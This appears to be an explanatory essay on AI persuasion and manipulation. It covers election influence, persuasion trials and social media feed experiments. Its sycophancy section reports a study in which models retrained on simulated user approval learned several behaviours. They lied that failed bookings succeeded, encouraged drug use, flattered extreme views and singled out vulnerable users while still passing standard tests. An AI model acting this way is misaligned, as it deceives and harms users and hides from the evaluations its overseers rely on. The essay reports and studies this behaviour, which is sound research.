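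A poster or a television advertisement has to make the same case to everyone. A chatbot can use each reply in a conversation to choose what to write next, because the replies show which reasons matter to the other person, which facts she disputes and what she is afraid of. Harari points out that the bot may well change her opinions, while it is pointless for her to try to change the opinions it declares.

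Language models can learn to manipulate people without being programmed to do so. They learn by imitating text, and novels and internet arguments are full of people flattering, frightening and misleading one another. Carroll and colleagues consider this the simplest way a language model could come to manipulate, and note that such material is hard to filter out of training data because manipulation is often subtle.

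Con artists have always tailored what they say to each target, but doing so takes time. Another reader at Econlib described a common fraud that starts with a text message to an apparently wrong number, followed by weeks or months of friendly chat before any request for money. Suppose that one target in 200 eventually loses $20,000. Each target is then worth $100 on average, so a gang that spends $500 in wages on each will lose money, while one that spends $5 per target on a chatbot will get back twenty times its costs. The chatbot in this example makes people worse off by making the fraud profitable, even though it is no more convincing than the person it replaces.

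Harari worries more about intimacy between people and AI. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, announced that a chatbot he was working on had become sentient, and lost his job over it. Harari asks what else AI could induce people to do if it can get them to risk their jobs. One engineer is not much evidence about people in general, but the episode shows that a person can become attached to a chatbot even when nobody has given it the task of winning his loyalty. Laboratory studies have also found that conversations with AI can shift deeply held beliefs, though the shift may not last.

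### Flattery learned from approval

Sycophancy can arise from a company's attempt to please its customers, even if no con artist or foreign government is involved. Chatbot users can often rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and a company can train the model to produce more of whatever gets a thumbs up. If people approve of flattery, the model will learn to flatter. This is reward hacking, as in the boat-racing game, except that the points come from users' ratings.

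Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this could go. They took a small model that its makers had already trained to be safe, had other language models play the users, and repeatedly retrained it on the simulated users' approval. Within a few rounds, it had picked up harmful habits in each of four settings:

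- When simulated users told it about urges such as drug use or violence, it encouraged them.
- When a flight booking failed, it claimed that the booking had gone through, or asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in that weather.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
- When users asked about politics, it agreed with them, however extreme their views.

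In another version of the first setting, only 2 percent of users approved of bad advice. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave nearly everyone else proper advice. Training would produce this because a model earns more approval if it can tell the two groups apart. If 980 of 1,000 users approve only of honest answers and the other 20 only of encouragement, a model earns 980 thumbs up by being honest with everyone, 20 by encouraging everyone, and 1,000 by giving each group what it approves of.

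A problem confined to one user in fifty is also hard to find. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and abusive language, and the model trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored no worse than the original. When they added safety examples to the training, the model did better on such tests but still gave vulnerable users harmful advice. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

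The study's main weakness is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the results held when the descriptions did not say so outright. They also admit that the setting with undecided users was unrealistic, because those users enjoyed the harmful choice and then rated the chatbot more highly. We therefore can't infer from the study how often commercial chatbots behave like this. It does show that a weak model and an ordinary training method are enough to produce targeted manipulation if some users reward it, as some real users plausibly would.

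### When does influence count as manipulation?

Nearly everything people read or watch influences them, so critics of feeds and chatbots need a way to distinguish manipulation from other influence. Carroll and colleagues found that definitions of manipulation by a machine draw on four ideas, none of which works well alone: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. To find such incentives, researchers can diagram what affects what and look for a path from the system's actions through the user's state of mind to the reward. In the click example, the path runs from the outrage post to the user's taste for outrage to later clicks. But a system may never act on an incentive, and some incentives are welcome. For example, a program that chooses mathematics exercises gets its reward by changing what pupils believe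 about mathematics.

Covertness means that the person doesn't realise how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, because a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she doesn't. This seems too simple, because guilt trips can work even when the victim sees exactly what is going on, as Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) point out in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. A chatbot that begged a lonely user not to log off would be openly guilt-tripping her.

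Harm is even harder to define. One definition holds that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it, but "without it" could mean a chronological feed, a rival company's feed or no feed at all. Her own judgment may not help either. Russell says in the World Economic Forum interview that someone whom a feed has turned into an extremist doesn't resent the change, because he now thinks he used to be deluded. People are usually also glad of the ways a good newspaper changes them. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month. This gives the company a standard that its feed did not create, though the company may prefer to ignore it.

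The greatest difficulty is intent, since most people think of a manipulator as someone who means to manipulate. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which does not require a mind, a system intends an effect if we can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective. They cite a stricter test by co-author Henry Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, foresees that its action will cause the result, can observe the result and benefits from it.

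The system that maximised total clicks passes this test for intent. It could have shown neutral posts, it records clicks, it predicted that outrage would raise them, and the rise served its objective. The system that found outrage by chance after three experiments fails because it did not predict the effect. Both leave the user clicking on outrage 60 percent of the time, so she could never tell which system she had used. If manipulation requires intent, however, only the first system manipulated her.

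It is also hard to find out what a real system foresees. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Williams and colleagues found that their models' reasoning often showed a willingness to deceive users, nearly always justified as being for the users' own good. This suggests intent but doesn't prove it, because other studies have found that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

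The law may not have to settle whether a system has intentions. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests treating the designer's intention as the system's, which works for a swarm that somebody built to deceive a town, but less well for a system that learned something its designers never wanted. For those cases the paper points to foreseeable harm, the standard that courts use for negligence. Under that standard, a company that watched its users' click rates climb from 25 to 60 percent and left the feed running could hardly defend itself by saying that the software had no intentions.

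## How persuasive is AI in controlled experiments?

The case for worrying about manipulation depends on how well AI changes minds, which researchers measure with randomised experiments. Participants rate how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot that argues for it, and rate it again. A control group has no conversation or chats about something neutral. The effect is the difference between the groups' average ratings afterwards, in points on the scale. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved from 40 to 50, or that one in five people moved by 50 points while the rest stayed put, so it doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

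Older AI systems were about as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour, but worse at changing intentions. This finding comes from Huang and Wang's review of 121 experiments with almost 54,000 participants, described in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* Newer models can shift opinions even with a short text. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 participants, in which messages from openly available models changed attitudes on issues as polarised as a ban on assault weapons.

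### Policies, candidates and conspiracy theories

AI is more persuasive in conversation than in a short text. In the largest trial so far, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with the control group, talking with the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, talking with GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5, and reading a 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

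Opinions about American presidential candidates moved less. Before the 2024 election, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). People who already favoured the bot's candidate became slightly more supportive, and opponents' views shifted more. According to The Star's *Studies* (2025), the bots moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards Harris, while similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. The American effect may have been smaller because Americans had already heard most of the arguments about Trump. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about one in 25 participants in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, said they had changed how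 they intended to vote. About a third of the American effect remained at a follow-up.

AI can also talk people out of mistakes. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. The participants explained what they believed and why, and the model responded to their evidence. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, equivalent to going from 80 percent sure to about 64 percent sure. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the model's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

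This effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months", according to the paper as quoted by Nieman Lab, whereas more than half of the effect on policy views was gone after one month. This may be because people who form a new opinion on housing will soon hear arguments against it, but have no reason to believe in a photograph again once they learn it is fake.

### AI against champion debaters

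An effect of 10 points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI competed with people to change the opinions of 6,923 participants or get money from them. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were chatting with a person or a machine.

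In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued by text for one of ten British policies. They included ordinary online workers, the winners of a tournament among 1,154 such workers, and canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The strongest group was 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten policies, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

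| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about 1 point, which could be chance. The highest estimate for any individual debater was still 4 points below the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to people, depending on the group.

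The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers were recruited from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

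Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, its participants got another £1 to divide, and neither Claude nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect.

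The chat software may have handicapped the human debaters a little, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. They were also arguing with strangers, and someone the listener already knows and trusts might do much better.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

The most obvious difference between the AI and the debaters was how much they wrote. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. In one version of the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

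They think the number of factual claims explains this. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. But the restriction changed the length, speed and content of the messages together, and a long, fast message may also work because it gives the reader less chance to think of objections.

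The 2025 trial did more to test the likely causes separately. For each change, the table gives the effect without it and the extra effect of adding it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues added the baselines used here to *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* in the version accepted by *Science*.

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Extra effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
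| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Selection of the most persuasive replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Selection of the most persuasive replies, companies' own models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Personal information about the listener | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The first row implies that the effect grows with the logarithm of computing power. If a model uses k times as much as the best models of 2025, the estimate is

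effect = 10.6 + 1.6 × log₁₀(k).

Doubling the effect to 21.2 points would take more than four million times as much computing power. The estimate is also uncertain, because size and persuasiveness were not reliably linked among models whose developers had carried out the later stage of training, which shapes how a model answers, in their own ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version because this later training had changed, though the two were thought to be about the same size. Bigger models therefore need not become irresistible. But the formula describes models that all used similar methods of persuasion, so it is a poor guide to a superintelligence that might find a better one.

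The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. Training a chatbot to imitate 9,000 successful conversations did not make it significantly more persuasive.

Personal tailoring had surprisingly little effect. The researchers gave models the listener's opinions and reasons, and in some versions also age, gender and party, but no method added more than 1 point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results concern what a model knows about someone in advance. Even without a profile, a chatbot can respond to what the listener writes, which may partly explain why conversation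 was more persuasive than the 200-word message. Argyle and colleagues, however, found no clear benefit from interaction.

AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* points out that these chatbots did best with calm, factual conversation, while campaign messages rely heavily on fear, anger and hope. In the 2025 trial, telling a model to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

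### More claims and more false ones

The conversations were calm and factual in tone, but many of the AI's claims were wrong. Across all the 2025 conversations, fact-checking software rated 81 percent of claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made far more claims, but the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. Selecting the most persuasive replies also lowered accuracy, by about 2 percentage points in the open models.

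They then estimated that a system combining everything that worked would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation and get 29.7 percent of them wrong, which is between six and seven false claims. The average system in the trial made 5.6 claims per conversation and got 16 percent of them wrong, or about one false claim.

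False claims don't seem to make these systems more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded no better. More likely, a model under pressure to produce many facts runs out of good ones and starts adding doubtful ones. The model that Costello and colleagues used made almost no errors and was still persuasive, so a model can persuade without being inaccurate. But in the experiments of 2026, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had lied.

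The chatbots made 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds. Hardly anyone could assess claims at that speed, which matters for whether the chatbots persuaded people or manipulated them. The same method works in either direction. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Costello and others showed that language models can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them.

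Errors may also be more common on one political side. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to Nature Asia, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

### Do small models come close?

Evidence from 2025 suggests that a few companies could not control access to persuasive AI, because the most advanced models are not the only ones that persuade people well. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model that anyone can download, and Meta trained it with about a fiftieth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4o. On its own, it moved opinions by about 6 points. With selection of the most persuasive replies, it moved them by about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and was roughly three quarters of the effect of the best model in the trial.

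Nine points is also close to what the elite debaters achieved a year later, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different topics and control groups.

A version of GPT-4o, a larger model, scored the small model's replies, and the researchers had to pay for tens of thousands of conversations to train this scoring model. Somebody with a laptop could run Llama but could not easily repeat the whole procedure. A political party or a well-funded gang could repeat it, and would need to collect the conversations only once.

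These trials are good evidence that a relatively simple system can be persuasive. They are weaker evidence about narrow AI in the older sense, because even the smallest models tested were general-purpose language models that the researchers told to argue. None of the trials tested a recommender system, so we can't learn from them whether feeds change people's opinions.

### A forecast about persuasion

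The 2026 experiments partly test Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The debaters and canvassers were trained, and a lead of 4 to 6 points, or three times as much money, is meaningful. The experiments match the forecast less closely on whether people were persuaded to act against their own interests.

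The first three experiments measured opinions, not actions. This gap matters because, in earlier work cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, the conversations that changed attitudes most were less effective at getting people to take political action. The donation experiment did measure an action, which cost participants up to £1. But giving £1 to Save the Children is hardly against your interests if you care about children, and most people can afford it. Narayanan and Kapoor also especially emphasize teams of people with simple automated tools, whereas the canvassers worked alone and couldn't paste in a prepared paragraph.

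The experiments have not refuted the forecast as worded, but they make it harder to believe. Suppose a fraudster invents a children's charity and uses Claude's conversations from the experiment word for word, changing only the charity's name. A listener who gives him a pound has acted against her interests, but she has heard the same arguments and made the same decision as someone who gave to the real charity. AI would lose its advantage only if people resisted it better when the request was dishonest, and the participants' failure to notice false claims suggests that many would not. People probably do become more careful when asked for their savings instead of a pound, and no trial has yet compared AI with experts at stakes like that.

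### From a trial to an electorate

A trial measures the effect on people who have had the conversation. To estimate the effect on a whole electorate, we also need to know how many voters have it and how much of the effect lasts until election day:

average shift = effect × share of voters reached × share of the effect that lasts.

If a chatbot moves people by 4 points, reaches 5 percent of voters and half of the effect lasts, the average shift is

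4 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.1 points.

This is a shift in attitudes, so we need a separate calculation for votes. If one person in 25 changes her voting intention after the conversation, as in the American trial, and the other figures stay the same, one voter in 1,000 changes sides. If all of these voters switch to the same candidate, the gap between the two candidates changes by 0.2 percentage points, which would decide only a very close election.

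Each of the three factors could be quite different, and reach could vary most.

| Effect (points) | Voters reached | Share that lasts | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 50% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 5% | 14% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 5% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The second row uses the share of the AI's effect that remained after 5 to 10 months in the 2026 experiments. It would suit a campaign that talks to voters only early in the year. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it, so the figure is hard to apply to people who talk to a chatbot every day.

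Even 5 percent may be optimistic for a campaign. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 midterm elections. People who ask chatbots about politics mostly want facts, such as the election date, and far fewer ask whom to vote for. A campaign would have to find people willing to discuss politics with its bot for ten minutes. The last row is more plausible for a company that gave a political slant to the answers of a chatbot half the country already uses.

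The size of the effect outside a trial is also uncertain. Participants were paid to take part, so they were more attentive than most voters would be. But they engaged with the chatbots willingly. In 2025 they could collect their fee after two exchanges, and they stayed for seven on average. Nearly all the results also rely on self-reported opinions, and some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They would be unlikely to keep doing so for 5 to 10 months, so the small effect that remained in 2026 was probably real.

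People in Lin and colleagues' trials knew that an AI would try to persuade them, which might have put them on their guard. Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive, so a bot that poses as a neighbour may gain less from the disguise than one would expect. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT argued for the consensus among academic economists and was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. A party's official chatbot might therefore be less persuasive than the supposedly neutral ones in most of the trials.

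The trials also let one side argue without an opponent, which rarely happens in an election. If two parties have equally good chatbots and reach the same voters, their effects may largely cancel out. A party would then gain most by reaching voters the other doesn't, or by using a better model. If both parties use the same company's model, the company could give one side an advantage by deciding which arguments the model will make.

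## What harm is AI already doing?

The United States has held two national elections since ChatGPT came out, and AI played only a small part in the first. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaign, according to NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026). Foreign operators also had little success with AI. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes an Iranian group that used ChatGPT to write articles for five websites and comments for more than a dozen invented people on X. Most of the posts got few or no likes or shares, according to Engadget's *OpenAI shut down an Iranian influence op that used ChatGPT*. OpenAI put the operation in category 2 of a six-step scale, meaning it was active on several platforms but real people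 did not seem to be spreading its material.

Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, said in a Michigan Public report (2024) that AI let operators write more and translate better. He said they were still held back by the need to get their text in front of people in a way that seemed credible.

### The 2026 midterms

Two years later, campaigns were using AI openly. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that its researchers had found 164 AI ads by early September 2026. By the last weekend before the vote on 3 November, they had found close to 300, and sponsors had spent over $187 million promoting them, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico,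 the Democratic candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* reports that more than 90 percent of the money went to support Republicans.

The $187 million is a rough figure. It includes ads in which AI only improved the pictures, and the Wesleyan researchers write in Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026) that viewers can't necessarily tell these from ads made before AI. But the researchers also miss ads because they rely on news reports, disclaimers and their own coders to find them. Only 27 percent of the ads they had found by October carried an AI disclaimer.

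El-Sayed and Talarico both won, and the Democrats won the midterms by a landslide, as many polls had predicted. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, told KPBS that many of the AI ads were too absurd to work. A programmer from north Dallas remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" but could not recall anything else about the ads.

The results don't show that the ads had no effect, though. A candidate who won by six points might have won by seven without them. In the Texas Republican primary, an ad supporting Ken Paxton showed his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Cornyn lost the primary and Paxton lost to Talarico in November, but neither result proves that the ads worked or failed.

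To measure the effect, someone would have to decide by lot where the ads run. Suppose a party shows them in 100 of 200 similar areas, and that for other reasons the change in the party's vote varies between areas with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between the two groups then has a standard error of

3 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.42 points.

This experiment would probably detect a 1.2-point effect but would usually miss a half-point effect, which is enough to decide a close race. The midterms were far less informative because Republican campaigns ran most of the AI ads in a year when voters were turning against Republicans anyway.

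Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects viewers to be unable to recognise AI ads by 2028. He also expects campaigns to target individuals based on their online activity, which he thinks will make the ads more effective. The persuasion trials give less reason to expect targeting to help, since tailoring arguments to the listener added less than a point.

### How foreign operations found readers

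Most foreign operations in 2026 had the problem Nimmo described. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, followed three groups of China-linked accounts on X and found that they mostly drew attention from their own circles. A Russian operation called Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 automated ones to spread 150,000 posts aimed at American, Israeli and French elections at once. CNA reports that US intelligence agencies considered the foreign efforts minimal overall. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned that some operations may have gone unnoticed.

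Influence operators did better when they published in outlets that already had an audience. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind seven invented Western journalists who had published almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Fakti's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* describes how the operators wrote drafts in English, had ChatGPT edit them to suit each outlet, and had it write the emails to editors. One of the outlets, Middle East Monitor, has nearly two million followers on Facebook. The operators also had ChatGPT write comments from invented readers, but these drew little attention.

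The accounts came from Iran, but OpenAI could not establish who ran them. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm working for a client, according to Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*. Most of the articles were about US-Iran relations, and few were about the midterms.

OpenAI rated this operation 4 out of 6. It gave a 5, its highest rating so far, to a Russian operation that controlled a research centre in Latin America through an invented woman called Mia Clark. The centre's local employees wrote most of its original material and probably did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI said both operations resembled sophisticated pre-AI operations, with AI doing some of the work. So the higher ratings are weak evidence that AI has made propaganda more effective. Much of the success came from persuading editors and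 employees to cooperate, although fluent English made the editors easier to fool.

### A false story repeated by chatbots

On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared of a man claiming to be a former student of Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee, and accusing him of misconduct. The video was fake, and the person whose name it used said he was not the man in it, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). More than 850,000 people watched it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had spread a similar false accusation in 2024 about Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president.

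The next morning, Google's Gemini chatbot, the AI Overview above Google's search results, and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt, who used to run the US government's centre for countering foreign influence, explains that when a false story is new, nobody has published a rebuttal, so a chatbot that searches the web finds only the story. Brandt thinks an answer from a chatbot carries more authority than a post from a stranger. She adds that Storm-1516 may not have been targeting chatbots. Google and Microsoft did not answer questions from NewsGuard, the company that found the false answers, and it isn't known how many voters saw them.

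Chatbots usually do better than this. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked AI tools and search engines 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, and they presented them unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. AI summaries in search engines did worse than ordinary results. A year earlier, NewsGuard had found that ten leading chatbots repeated false news claims 35 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*, but the two tests are too different to show a trend. The false stories in the NPR test had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so there had often been time to correct them. There is much less time to correct a story released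 two weeks before an election, when people are already voting.

Chatbots are also better at rejecting false claims than at refusing to make fake images. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute. Six chatbots rejected every false claim about rigged elections, even when testers pressed them. But every tool the Center tried for images, video or sound made convincing fakes, including an official-looking memo that reported millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots failed to recognise fakes, even ones they had made. When testers asked an AI tool called Runway for a picture of someone tampering with ballots, it replaced the ballots with ordinary letters, but Gemini put the ballots back into the picture.

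A smaller but more ordinary problem is that chatbots sometimes give people wrong answers about when or where to vote. Bode and Groome report a study in which most chatbots answered such questions correctly 92 to 95 percent of the time, and less often in Spanish.

### Supply, demand and trust

Misinformation researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI's effect on misinformation were overblown. There was already more false material online than anyone could read, yet most people saw little of it. Those who saw a lot were a small group with strong political views or little trust in institutions, and they went looking for it. In their view, demand limits how much misinformation people consume, so a larger supply changes little. They also expected more realistic fakes to make little difference, because people could already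 deceive others with ordinary editing software or a misleading caption.

The midterms mostly fit this argument. Foreign accounts produced huge numbers of posts that hardly anyone read, and voters forgot the ads. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) also cites several studies that found social media users encounter misleading or untrustworthy material relatively rarely. But an average can hide a small group of people who read a lot of it, and they can do harm if some of them turn violent. The argument also works best where people choose what to read. A voter who asked Gemini whether anyone had accused Talarico of abuse may have wanted the truth but got the false story from a tool she trusted.

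Others think that the main damage doesn't show up in vote counts. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication scholar in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat is that people slowly lose trust in institutions. He has studied deepfakes in several countries and says their existence lets people dismiss real evidence as invented. Suppose a viewer sees a recording of a politician taking a bribe and has no way to check it. If she knows that one in 100 such recordings is fake, she should be 99 percent sure that this one is real. If half are fake, she should be only 50 percent sure, which makes it easier for a politician who did take a bribe to deny it.

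AI has plausibly reduced people's trust, but nobody has shown by how much. In a survey by the University of California San Diego, 61 percent of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms, but warnings about deepfakes could cause that concern as well as deepfakes themselves. Americans' trust in their institutions was also falling long before AI could make a convincing video, so researchers would have to separate AI's effect from other causes.

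### Do feeds change what people think?

Social media feeds have shaped what people see for much longer than chatbots have. Researchers have tested them on real users, most extensively with Meta during the 2020 election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. The users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil language on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both. After three months, their political knowledge and their hostility towards the other side had not measurably changed.

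A second experiment from that election, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, showed 23,377 users about a third fewer posts from people and pages with similar politics. This had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt what many people concluded from these results, that feeds have little political effect. In the summer of 2023, the researchers assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the ranked feed or the chronological one for seven weeks. Some had to switch from their usual feed and others kept it. The table shows how much switching changed the share of users, in percentage points, compared with users who kept their feed.

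| Share of users who | Switching the ranked feed on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Put Republican policy priorities first | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the changes in the middle column are statistically significant. Gauthier and colleagues think the last row helps explain this. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts, so people began following the accounts that wrote them and kept following them after the ranking was switched off. If the same happens on Facebook, the 2020 experiment would not have undone any effects that years of ranking had already had.

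Even so, neither switch changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one. The effects of switching the ranked feed on come from only about 1,200 people who had preferred the chronological feed, unlike the three quarters of users who had the ranked one. X is also just one platform, and its owner has strong political views, so we can learn little about feeds in general from the direction of the change.

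In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) re-ranked users' feeds on X. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed, for example, hatred of the other party or support for political violence. For a week in the summer of 2024, it moved such posts down in some users' feeds and added more of them to others'. People who saw fewer felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the US. The posts also made people angrier and sadder while reading, but the researchers found no such effect in the survey afterwards.

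The estimates are imprecise because the study had only 1,256 participants, and the true warming could be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Stray and colleagues then ran a longer test of five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 people taking part for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some rankings promoted posts that both parties' supporters would like, while another added reliable news. On average, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

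On a broader index of hostility, the effect was 0.027 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a random person with the altered feed will be less hostile than a random person with the ordinary feed about 50.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the feed had no effect. A change that small hardly matters for one person, though it could add up across a country. The effect might also be larger if a platform adopted the new ranking for everyone, because politicians and newspapers, who keep writing for the old feed during an experiment, could then start writing for the new one.

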